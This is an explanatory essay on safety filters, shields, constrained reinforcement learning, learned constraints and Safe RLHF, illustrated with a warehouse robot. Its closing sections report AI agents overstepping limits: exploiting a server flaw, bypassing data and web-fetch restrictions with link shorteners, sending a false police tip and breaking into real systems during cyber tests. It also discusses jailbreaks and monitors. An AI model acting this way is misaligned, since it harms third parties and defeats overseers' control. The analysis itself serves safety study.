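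Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that it requires either recorded data or knowledge of the system's dynamics, and that these filters don't guarantee that the machine can carry out the actions they require. If the designers used the plain distance $d$ as $h$ and assumed that the robot could change its speed instantly, the rule with $\alpha = 1$ would be $v \le d$. A robot travelling at full speed 2 metres from a person obeys this rule, but to keep obeying it, the robot would have to brake at 2 metres per second squared, twice its maximum deceleration.

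Barrier functions can also enforce deadlines. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, want a robot to visit its charger regularly while it learns, without putting this in the reward. For a single visit to a fixed charger, their barrier function is

$$\text{time left} - \frac{\text{distance to charger}}{\text{top speed} - \text{largest disturbance}}.$$

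If the warehouse robot has 600 seconds left, is 300 metres from its charger and can lose up to 0.5 metres per second to slipping wheels, it needs 200 seconds to get there and has 400 to spare. The filter lets the robot work while it has spare time and sends it to the charger before that spare time runs out. The method also works if the charger moves unpredictably, as long as its speed stays below a known limit. It assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, and its designers tested it only in simulation.

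### Filters with a backup plan

A predictive filter doesn't need a formula for the safe set, because it checks each proposal by simulation:

1. It simulates the proposed action for one decision.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates a backup plan, such as full braking.
3. If the backup plan reaches a known safe state within a fixed time and without a violation, the robot carries out the proposal.
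4. Otherwise, the robot carries out the next step of the last backup plan that passed the check.

A robot that starts with a working backup plan will always have one, as long as the simulations are accurate. The fixed time has to be long enough for the plan to finish, which for the warehouse robot means at least twenty decisions.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues built a more elaborate filter for a small drone. In simulation, it planned 20 steps ahead, 50 times a second, to find the smallest change to the proposed action that would keep the drone safe. The plan had to work for every error in the drone's model up to a fixed bound. For the real drone, they set this bound at 0.052 because the measured errors included many outliers, the largest of which was 0.127. The real drone's errors could therefore exceed those the filter allowed for.

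### Monitors that only stop the system

Standing still is usually safe for the warehouse robot, so a monitor that only applies the brakes can prevent most collisions. It has to brake early enough, so its designers need to know the braking distance, as they would for a filter. It also stops the robot when a small turn would have been enough to avoid a collision.

A monitor that raises an alarm instead is useful only if somebody has time to respond. At full speed and 2.5 metres from a person, the robot has a quarter of a second before it must start to brake.

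Stopping the system can also be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) use the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and must be off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. A monitor that switched the pump off at every sign of trouble could let the mine flood. When stopping is dangerous, the filter needs a safe backup plan, such as landing the drone or driving the car onto the shoulder.

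### What a perfect filter costs

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't reduce how much reward an agent can earn, compared with the best safe policy. Many researchers had assumed that a filter must reduce reward because it restricts what the agent can do.

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the agent carries out when its policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. As before, let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions that are certain to keep the agent in the largest invariant safe set, $\Omega^*$. The filter $\phi$ is perfect if it always returns an action from $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and never changes a proposal that is already in that set.

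The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered environment, the highest achievable value satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big\} = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

The two maxima are equal because the agent can carry out every safe action by proposing it, and cannot carry out any unsafe one. The right-hand side is the equation for the best safe policy. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so both problems have the same optimal value. If a learner finds a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of that optimal value in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the real one.

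Oh and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm converges on ordinary problems, it converges in the filtered environment too, as long as its usual requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent starts every training episode inside $\Omega^*$, which must not be empty.
- The transition probabilities and the reward function never change, and rewards are bounded.
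- A perfect filter exists and never changes.

A robot with a ten-year life is unlikely to satisfy the last two. If dust halves its braking force, a filter computed for the original brakes will pass unsafe actions. As long as conditions stay the same, one filter can serve any number of tasks, and the designers can change the reward or replace the policy without recomputing the filter.

Oh and colleagues also measured reward in their tests with a simulated car, which used Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. The car had to drive to a goal among four pillars or drive fast around a circle, staying inside a square of walls in both tasks. The filter that simulated a stop allowed no violations, and the filter with a learned safety value function allowed some. For comparison, they trained the same standard algorithm with no filter, ending the episode at each violation, and an agent with constrained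 policy optimisation.

Over five runs per method, both filtered agents matched the standard learner's reward on the goal task. Constrained policy optimisation took much longer to reach the same level. On the circle task, the agent with the simulation-based filter learned fastest and earned the most reward.

These results support the theorem, but the absence of violations applies only to training on the two tasks. The backup policy had already trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The walls and pillars also never moved, so the car was always safe once it had stopped.

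### Slow learning and repeated overrides

The theorem describes the reward an agent can eventually reach, not how long it takes to reach it. A filter can speed up learning by keeping the agent away from useless, dangerous situations, as it did on the circle task, but it can also slow learning.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe a problem they call action aliasing, in which a filter turns different unsafe actions into the same safe one. Suppose the filter limits a warehouse robot to 0.5 metres per second near a person, and the best speed for its task there is 0.3. The filter changes proposals of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second to 0.5, so they all earn the same reward. A learner that improves its policy by small changes then gets no signal that 1.5 is closer to the best speed than 2.

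The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of the difference between the proposed action and the one carried out. If the weight is 1 and the filter reduces the action to 0.5, the penalty is 2.25 for proposing 2 and 1 for proposing 1.5, so the learner has a reason to slow down. A policy that proposes only safe actions receives no penalty.

Designers can also make the filter part of the policy, so that the learner can calculate how each correction depends on the proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the highest achievable value is the same whether the filter is inside or outside the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was inside, but with a suitable penalty this version matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

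Another complaint is chattering, in which the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them, so the machine moves jerkily. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied this with a simulated drone following a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. A drone trained without a filter or any penalty scored 222 out of 250 when it flew without the filter, but 200 with it. A drone trained with the filter, a penalty for corrections and safe starting points scored 214 with the filter, and its controls changed less than half as sharply.

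Training with the filter also reduced the share of training steps with a violation from 83 to 0.2 per cent, and the drone needed less practice, but each training step took about five times as long to compute. The final score was only slightly higher than with a simpler method, in which a drone trained without the filter but received a small penalty for violations. That drone scored 210 when flying with the filter. The larger benefit of training with the filter was therefore preventing violations during training.

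### Training with a filter and removing it later

Yang and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to avoid obstacles without a filter, because its computing power is limited and its sensors are noisy. They trained it with a barrier-function filter and a penalty based on the same function, then removed the filter.

The first test of the idea used a simple simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows its success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

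| Training method | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Without the filter, the agent trained with only a filter did worse than the agent trained with no safety measures. The filter had corrected the agent's mistakes, so the agent had little reason to learn to avoid them. With the penalty, the agent learned to avoid most collisions, but it still failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

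The filter added little to what the agent learned from the penalty, and the difference between 91.9 and 92.7 per cent could be chance. The gap was wider, at 87.6 against 91.7 per cent, when random disturbances affected both training and testing.

After training with the barrier function, the humanoid, a Unitree G1, avoided obstacles without a filter, even when its operators commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the barrier function failed to do. However, removing the filter also removes the safety guarantee. For a robot that must operate for ten years without striking anyone, designers should keep the filter if the robot can run it.

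### When the filter's model is wrong

Georgescu and colleagues tested what happens when a shield's assumptions fail, using the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. During training, the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step underwater. In the test, it used two units per step once its supply had fallen to 48 of a maximum 64.

A fixed shield designed for the slower consumption rate lets the submarine stay down too long when the faster rate applies. Surfacing from the greatest depth takes 23 steps, so the shield can let the submarine stay there until about 24 units are left. At the faster rate, those units last only 12 steps and run out when the submarine is about halfway up.

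One adaptive shield has a monitor that checks events against the shield's assumptions. When an assumption fails, the agent pauses and a program weakens the assumption to fit what happened. The program then checks whether the agent can still meet all its requirements. If not, it weakens some of them before building a new shield.

In Seaquest, the program changed the assumption to allow either rate. A full supply of oxygen now lasted only 40 steps, but a trip to the bottom and back takes 46. So the program dropped the requirement to reach divers in two depth ranges and kept the rule that oxygen must never run out.

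The table shows the averages over five training runs. "Safe" means that the submarine never ran out of oxygen.

| Agent | Reward in training | Reward in test | Safe in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed shield, oxygen only | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Fixed shield, oxygen and depth | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| Shield repaired in advance | 262 | 76 | 100% |
| Adaptive shield | 225 | 59 | 100% |
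| Constrained policy optimisation | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 20 | 22 | 100% |

Both fixed shields failed almost every time. The two constrained learners stayed safe without any information about the change, because their policies were already cautious enough to handle the faster oxygen loss, but in training they earned less than a tenth of the adaptive shield's reward. The adaptive shield's lead over them in the test is less certain because its results varied widely between runs.

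In the mine pump test, high water and methane sometimes occurred together, which the designers had assumed would never happen. The rules then required the pump to be on and off at the same time. A fixed shield that enforced both rules had a success rate of zero, and this time the constrained learners reached only 1 per cent. The adaptive shield reached 100 per cent after its program changed the water rule to apply only when there is no methane.

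That score should be interpreted with care because Georgescu and colleagues measured success against the changed rules, which permit flooding while methane is present. Preferring a flood to an explosion is sensible, but the people responsible for the mine should make that choice in advance. The method also relies on pausing the agent during the repair. This is possible in a game but not for a robot moving at full speed, and the first sign of dust on the floor may be that the robot fails to stop in time.

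### Filters compared with constraints on learning

| | Constraint in the learning problem | Separate filter | Monitor that stops the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the requirement is stored | In the cost and budget during training, then in the policy itself | In a separate program | In a separate program |
| What the agent learns | To avoid actions that proved costly in training | To earn reward with the filter's help, but not necessarily to propose safe actions | Possibly to avoid stops, if they cost it reward |
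| What designers must know first | How to measure the harm | What each action could lead to, and a safe alternative | How to detect danger early enough, and that stopping is safe |
| If someone removes it | A finished policy stays the same, but one that is still learning may become unsafe | Protection ends at once | Protection ends at once |
| If it is wrong | The agent may learn to cause harm that the cost omits | It passes unsafe actions or blocks useful ones | It misses dangers or stops the system needlessly |
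| Who can update it | Engineers who can retrain the policy | Engineers who can change and check the filter, usually without retraining | The same as for a filter |

The last row matters most for an agent with a long operational life. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), designers who build a formal requirement into the policy must produce a new policy whenever the requirement, the environment or the reward changes. A shield treats the policy as a black box, so engineers can correct the braking distance in one place and test the correction. The policy may chatter until it learns to work with the corrected shield, but the robot is safe in the meantime if the correction is right.

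A constraint on learning needs less knowledge at the start than a filter does, because the learner finds out which actions lead to a close pass by trying them. This is a good reason to use such constraints in a simulator and for minor harms, and to use a filter for harms that must not happen even once.

### Why a filter doesn't fix the reward

Like a constraint on learning, a filter leaves the agent free to maximise a flawed reward within the set of permitted actions. If the warehouse robot keeps dropping the same parcel with nobody nearby, the filter allows all of these actions. Oh and colleagues' theorem also applies here, and guarantees that a perfect filter does not reduce the reward the robot earns this way.

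A filter can accidentally make some bad behaviour less rewarding. Suppose it slows the robot near people, so that a trip through the packing area takes 90 seconds instead of 60. The robot can then make 40 deliveries an hour by that route and 48 by going around, so it learns to go around. But this only happens if the slowed trip takes longer than the detour, and the filter does nothing about reward hacking that doesn't endanger people.

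The penalty for corrections doesn't help either, because the agent can learn from it which proposals were unsafe but not which deliveries were real.

### When two layers give real protection

Designers can both train the policy to avoid harm and put a filter between it and the motors. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action on one trip in 10,000, and the filter misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000. If these failures are independent, an accident happens on one trip in 100 million. At 60 trips an hour, the robot makes 2.4 million trips in its life, so the expected number of accidents is 0.024.

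This calculation assumes that the policy is fairly safe without the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if the agent receives the normal reward after a correction, it never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. A robot trained this way might drive at people on every trip and rely on the filter to brake. The same filter would then fail on one trip in 10,000, and the expected number of accidents would be 240. Designers can check for this problem by running the policy in a simulator without the filter.

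The other assumption is that the two failures are independent. If $p$ and $q$ are the separate failure rates, and a shared error defeats both layers on a fraction $c$ of trips, the accident rate is

$$c + (1-c)\,p\,q.$$

With $p$ and $q$ both one in 10,000, a shared error on one trip in a million raises the expected number of accidents from 0.024 to about 2.4. Improving either layer separately would hardly reduce that number.

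It is easy to introduce the same error into both a filter and the learner it monitors. Yang and colleagues calculated both the filter and the learner's penalty from one barrier function, so a mistake in that function would affect both. In the mine, the designers' shield and the constrained learners' training both excluded the combination of high water and methane, and both the shield and the learners failed when it occurred. In Seaquest, the constrained learners stayed safe when the fixed shields failed, so a cautious policy might have made up for a shield's wrong assumption.

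If two of the warehouse robot's layers use the same camera, both will miss a packer the camera can't see, and if both assume a clean floor, they will brake too late on dust. The filter should therefore have its own sensor, such as a laser scanner, and use a braking force that the robot has measured recently. Engineers should also record how often the filter overrides the policy. A sudden increase may mean that the floor, the people or the policy has changed, and engineers can investigate while the filter is still preventing collisions.

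## Learning the constraint from people, in robots and language models

Filters and constraints on learning both need someone to define harm. Passing "too close" to a person is harder to define than striking one. Experienced forklift drivers leave more room for a packer who is walking backwards with a box than for one who has seen them coming, but few could write a formula for this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Designers who can't write such a rule can try to learn it from people, by observing what they avoid or by asking them to label behaviour as safe or unsafe.

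### Learning from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from expert demonstrations. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) set out an early version of the idea in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. The designers know what the experts were trying to achieve, so they can calculate which routes would have achieved it better. If the experts never took those routes, the routes probably violated the constraint.

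Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Train an agent to maximise reward under the constraints found so far. At first there are none.
2. Compare its behaviour with the experts' behaviour.
3. Forbid something that the agent does and the experts never do.
4. Repeat until the agent behaves like the experts.

In the warehouse, the agent might first drive straight through the packing area. The drivers never do this, so the procedure forbids it. The agent then cuts behind the packing benches, where the drivers also never go, and the procedure forbids that too. In the third round, the agent takes the drivers' route, and the procedure stops.

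*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a statistical rule for choosing what to forbid. It assumes that experts usually, but not always, choose the better options. If $C$ is the set of forbidden behaviours, an expert makes a permitted run $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau' \text{ permitted}} e^{r(\tau')}}.$$

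Forbidding a run that no expert made removes a term from the sum, which makes the experts' runs more probable. Forbidding the highest-reward runs that the experts avoided raises this probability the most.

Suppose three routes lead to a bay, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the drivers take the route with reward 2 on all ten recorded trips. Without a constraint, the probability of this is less than one in a million. Forbidding the best route raises it to about 4 per cent, and forbidding the worst route as well raises it to 100 per cent. Maximizing likelihood alone would therefore forbid everything the drivers didn't do. To prevent this, the method subtracts a penalty for each constraint it adds, and with a suitable penalty it stops after forbidding the best route.

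### Why many constraints fit the same data

The drivers may have avoided the worst route because it was dangerous or because it was slow, and their trips look the same either way. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because different constraints explain the same demonstrations equally well.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that learners typically forbid everything the expert didn't do. A robot with such a constraint can only copy the drivers. The common remedy is to look for the smallest constraint that explains the data, but this can leave out real dangers. Suppose an open loading pit is in a corner where nobody has a reason to go. The drivers avoid it without changing their routes, so the smallest constraint doesn't include it. If the company later opens a bay beside the pit, the robot has a reason to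 go there and no rule against driving into the pit.

Kim and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by using demonstrations of many tasks that share one constraint. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If the drivers serve forty different bays, most parts of the floor lie on the quickest route to at least one of them. The parts they use are probably safe, and any they still avoid are probably dangerous.

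The problem is harder when the designers don't know the experts' reward either. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) points out that many combinations of reward and constraint produce the same behaviour. A driver who takes the long way round may be avoiding packers or prefer the smoother floor. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a constraint that limits the expert's behaviour makes the reward harder to infer. For example, a driver limited to 2 metres per second behaves the same whether they want to go slightly faster or much faster.

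Experts also make mistakes. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* suggests that its method would find constraints that make imperfect demonstrations look optimal. If a driver avoids an aisle out of habit, the robot may learn a pointless rule against using it. Worse, if drivers regularly pass too close to the packers, the robot may learn that this is allowed.

One way to handle the uncertainty is to estimate a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of choosing one, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) do in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Designers could then forbid any action with, say, more than a 1 per cent chance of breaking the experts' real rule.

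### Learning from labels

Demonstrations aren't always available, for instance when a robot's body is too unlike a person's. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn the cost from safety labels instead. The designers supply the reward and the budget. The agent practises, an evaluator labels some of its runs, and a neural network learns from the labels which actions are unsafe in which states. The agent then uses the learned cost to improve its policy with an ordinary Lagrangian method, and the cycle repeats.

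Nobody could label all 288,000 decisions in the warehouse robot's shift, so the evaluator watches a run in stretches and labels each one unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. The label doesn't show which decisions caused the problem, even if only three out of a hundred did.

In principle, the network could estimate the probability that each decision is safe and multiply these probabilities to get the probability for the whole stretch. Over long stretches this product collapses towards zero. Even if each decision has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the product over 1,000 decisions is 0.00004, which makes learning unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every decision the label of its stretch, and train the network on these unreliable labels. With enough data, its estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ approaches

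$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the pair appeared in stretches with each label. The learned cost is 1 if this share is below one half and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot drives through the entrance to the packing area in 80 labelled stretches, 50 of which include a close pass further in. The entrance is harmless, but its share of safe stretches is only 30/80, or 0.375, so the learned cost there is 1. The close passes appear only in unsafe stretches, so their share is 0 and their cost is also 1. The learned cost may therefore count safe behaviour as unsafe, but not the reverse. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy within the budget under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost.

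That is the right kind of error for a safety constraint, but the result holds only if the evaluator has labelled every state and action at least once and never overlooks a harm. Suppose a supervisor misses 60 per cent of the close passes at one corner, and nothing else goes wrong in those stretches. The share of safe labels is then 0.6, and the learned cost of a close pass there is zero.

To save the evaluator's time, the method requests labels only when a run contains enough states unlike those already labelled, so requests become rarer as training goes on. In one comparison, this rule led to about 1,950 requests on average, and the agent did better than agents that chose 2,000 runs at random or by the network's uncertainty. The rule would suit a long-lived robot because unfamiliar surroundings prompt new requests, but the robot must be able to detect the change. If it doesn't measure the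 floor's grip, it can't tell a dusty aisle from a clean one and won't request new labels.

Chirra and colleagues tested the method on eleven simulated tasks. In seven, it earned roughly 80 per cent or more of the reward of a Lagrangian learner that knew the true cost. The comparison was demanding because they averaged their own method over six training runs but used the other learner's best run. The constraint held less well on one task, in which a simple robot had to circle without crossing a boundary. The permitted cost was zero, but the agent broke the rule on 1.9 per cent of steps, compared with 0.4 per cent for the learner that knew the cost. The proof that errors go in only one direction applies to an ideal classifier, not to the network in the experiment.

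The labels were also easier to learn from than real ones because a program generated them from the true cost, so they were never wrong. On the driving, goal-reaching and box-pushing tasks, the evaluator had to label every decision separately. Contact with small obstacles was too brief for labels on longer stretches to be informative, and the untrained car was so unsafe that every longer stretch would have been labelled unsafe. The experiments therefore did not test whether labelling longer stretches saves labour on the hardest tasks.

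### How the agent finds the gaps

Overestimating a learned cost in some situations loses the robot some reward, but underestimating it can do much more damage than the size of the error suggests, because the robot has an incentive to find situations where the cost is too low.

Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 shortcuts that pass too close to people, and the learned cost flags 990 of them, making it 99 per cent accurate. A robot that picked among these shortcuts at random would use an unflagged one only once in a hundred times. But a robot that maximises reward within its budget learns that ten of the shortcuts do not count against the budget, so it uses those ten. Accuracy on a random sample of behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how safe the trained robot will be.

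New labels can correct this, since the evaluator sees what the agent has started to do. But under Chirra and colleagues' rule, the evaluator labels only unfamiliar states. If the evaluator has already seen the ten shortcuts and mislabelled them, the robot could use them for ten years without triggering another request for labels. Designers should also send the evaluator a random sample of familiar behaviour, particularly from places where the robot earns unusually high reward.

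A safety margin in the budget helps with small errors that occur everywhere. If true costs are at most 20 per cent higher than the estimates, a budget of 8 keeps the true total below 10. But the margin doesn't help with the ten shortcuts, because an estimated cost of zero fits within any budget.

A margin in the cost function can help. If the learned cost is 1 whenever the share of safe labels is below 0.9 instead of 0.5, the corner where the supervisor missed 60 per cent of close passes counts as unsafe again. But the robot then also avoids every harmless place where more than a tenth of the labelled stretches included a harm somewhere else, and in a busy warehouse those places could cover most of the floor.

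Chirra and colleagues tried the opposite adjustment, raising the budget to compensate on a task where the learned cost was too high, and the agent earned more reward. The policy is still guaranteed to be safe only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, whose size nobody knows in advance.

### Do learned prohibitions transfer better than learned goals?

Ray and colleagues conjectured that separating prohibitions from goals would make safety requirements easier to transfer between tasks. Liu and colleagues give an example that supports this. In it, experts always take a path worth 9 instead of the shortest path, which is worth 10. A learner can reproduce their choice either by forbidding a place on the shortest path or by subtracting 1.5 from the reward there.

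Suppose the same two paths exist in a new environment, but the experts' path is worth only 8. An agent with the prohibition still takes that path, while an agent with the penalty compares 8 with 8.5 and goes through the place the experts avoided. The penalty fails because the demonstrations only show that the experts were willing to give up 1 unit of reward, when they might have given up 100.

Learned constraints have also transferred between robots. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot worked for a simple point robot with a different reward and for a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as experts. Constraints from two other learning methods were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than a robot trained without a constraint. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with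 a simple robot and used it to train a four-legged robot on the same two tasks. The four-legged robot did about as well as one trained with the true cost function. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reports tests in which a real robot arm carried a tray and followed a wall.

These results show that prohibitions can transfer, but the simulated tests didn't compare them with learned goals. Whether a transferred constraint keeps a new robot safe also depends on which variables the constraint includes. Chirra and colleagues left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the learned cost so that it would apply to a different body. This works for keeping out of an area, but not for keeping a stopping distance. If a new warehouse robot has weaker brakes than the old one, the stopping distance learned from the old robot will transfer but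 be too short.

### Safe RLHF

Nobody can write a formula that identifies harmful answers, so developers of language models also use human judgments to teach the constraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, an answer that is somewhat dangerous can still score well by being very helpful.

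In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which uses a reward model to score how helpful a response is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. Training is then a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) in which each response counts as one action, so the budget limits average harm over all prompts. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on harm.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticise how Safe RLHF learns its costs. Its cost model learns partly from comparisons, in which people say which of two responses is more harmful. Even when both responses are harmless, the comparison pushes one of them towards a higher cost. The model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, but comparisons soon outnumber them. Five responses give five labels and ten comparisons, while 100 responses give 100 labels and 4,950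 comparisons. The paper constructs a case with only five responses in which the cost model classifies a safe one as unsafe.

They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggested calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scored this harmless response 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while their own model scored it 0.05.

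Their cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels, using 2,500 pairs of prompts and responses. The labels ignore the user's apparent intentions, so a response counts as unsafe if anyone could use it to do harm. In place of the Lagrange multiplier, they use a fixed penalty that applies only above the budget:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

This penalty applies only to cost above the budget, whereas an ordinary penalty applies to every unit of cost. In the earlier example of a robot with two routes, no ordinary penalty made an even mix the only best policy, but this one does at any weight above 4. Below the budget, the robot gains reward by taking route A more often, and above it, the penalty outweighs that gain. The weight needed still depends on the reward, as it does with an ordinary penalty.

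Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough weight keeps the excess cost as small as the designers like. The reasoning is that an agent will only exceed the budget if it gains more reward than it pays in penalties. If average reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the gain can't be more than $R_{\max}$, so the excess is at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}.$$

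Their theorem also allows rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, but the gain can then be twice as large, so the weight would have to double. They chose a moderate weight by experiment, and training doesn't necessarily find the best policy, so the theorem doesn't certify the model they trained.

On 120 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, the new model gave 14 unsafe responses and the Safe RLHF model gave 98. Pandit and colleagues counted these with their own cost model, which they had also used to train the new model. Human judgements are better evidence and show a smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, the new model won 59 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54 per cent on helpfulness, counting a tie as half a win. Against two other recent methods, it was only slightly ahead on harmlessness, at 51 to 52 per cent.

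Human experts also checked the cost model on responses to 1,000 prompts. It passed 898 of the new model's responses as safe, but the experts judged 56 of those (6 per cent) unsafe. It passed 786 of the Safe RLHF model's responses, of which the experts judged 72 (9 per cent) unsafe. If training had taught the new model to exploit gaps in the cost model, the error rate would probably have been higher on the new model's responses. There was no sign of this, but with a 6 per cent error rate, the cost model still has many gaps that a model could learn to exploit with longer training.

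Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, not for each response. If a harmful response counts as 1, any other counts as 0 and the limit on the average is 0.001, a model that meets the constraint may still give 1,000 harmful responses in a million. They argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the single worst case. They also warn that the model may become unsafe as people invent new jailbreaks.

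### Written rules and classifiers

Developers can also train a model on written rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. Most of the document explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but it includes firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A firm rule resembles a constraint with a budget of zero, because no amount of helpfulness is supposed to outweigh it.

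Such a rule can cover situations nobody foresaw, because the model can apply the reasons to new cases. But it affects behaviour only through training, which can make violations rare without making them impossible, even though the document uses the word "never".

A classifier that screens prompts and responses is a safety filter, so it works even when someone's prompts have led the model to break a rule. But it detects only the kinds of harm it has learned, and it sometimes blocks harmless text or lets harmful text through.

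Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day, and one in 1,000 includes a forbidden request. If the model refuses 999 in 1,000 of these requests, it gives ten harmful responses a day. If a classifier then catches 99 per cent of those responses, one gets through every ten days. If the classifier also wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless conversations, it interrupts about 10,000 people a day, which limits how strict developers can make the classifier.

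These figures assume that failures are independent, but people who want a forbidden answer keep trying. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats both the model and the classifier can reuse it and share it. The failure rate can then rise suddenly and sharply, even though neither the model nor the classifier has changed. Developers therefore need to keep searching for successful attacks and updating the classifier for as long as the model is in use.

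When a model acts as an agent, the filter must check its actions as well as its text. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment. If it finds one, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person, so it serves as both a filter and a monitor.

### Agents that work around restrictions

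Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows how agents can treat limits as obstacles. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal impact.

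Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages, and that in July it sent a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In a constrained problem, an agent with no permitted way to earn reward should accept earning none. One plausible explanation is that training rarely rewards a model for stopping. Anthropic is changing its training to make this behaviour less likely.

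More serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests where a model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyberattacks were off.

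Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four other incidents gives evidence about long tasks, because each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they broke into real systems. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, so these runs tested the models' judgement more than their obedience to a stated rule.

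A search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe. That is about one run in 69 million, compared with one in five in the UK tests. Most of the 481 million runs probably gave the model no opportunity or reason to do anything similar. A low average rate over ordinary tasks therefore doesn't show that a limit will hold when an agent has a reason and the means to break it.

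Anthropic also recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models always first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. The rates also don't show whether an agent becomes more likely to break a limit as a task gets longer.

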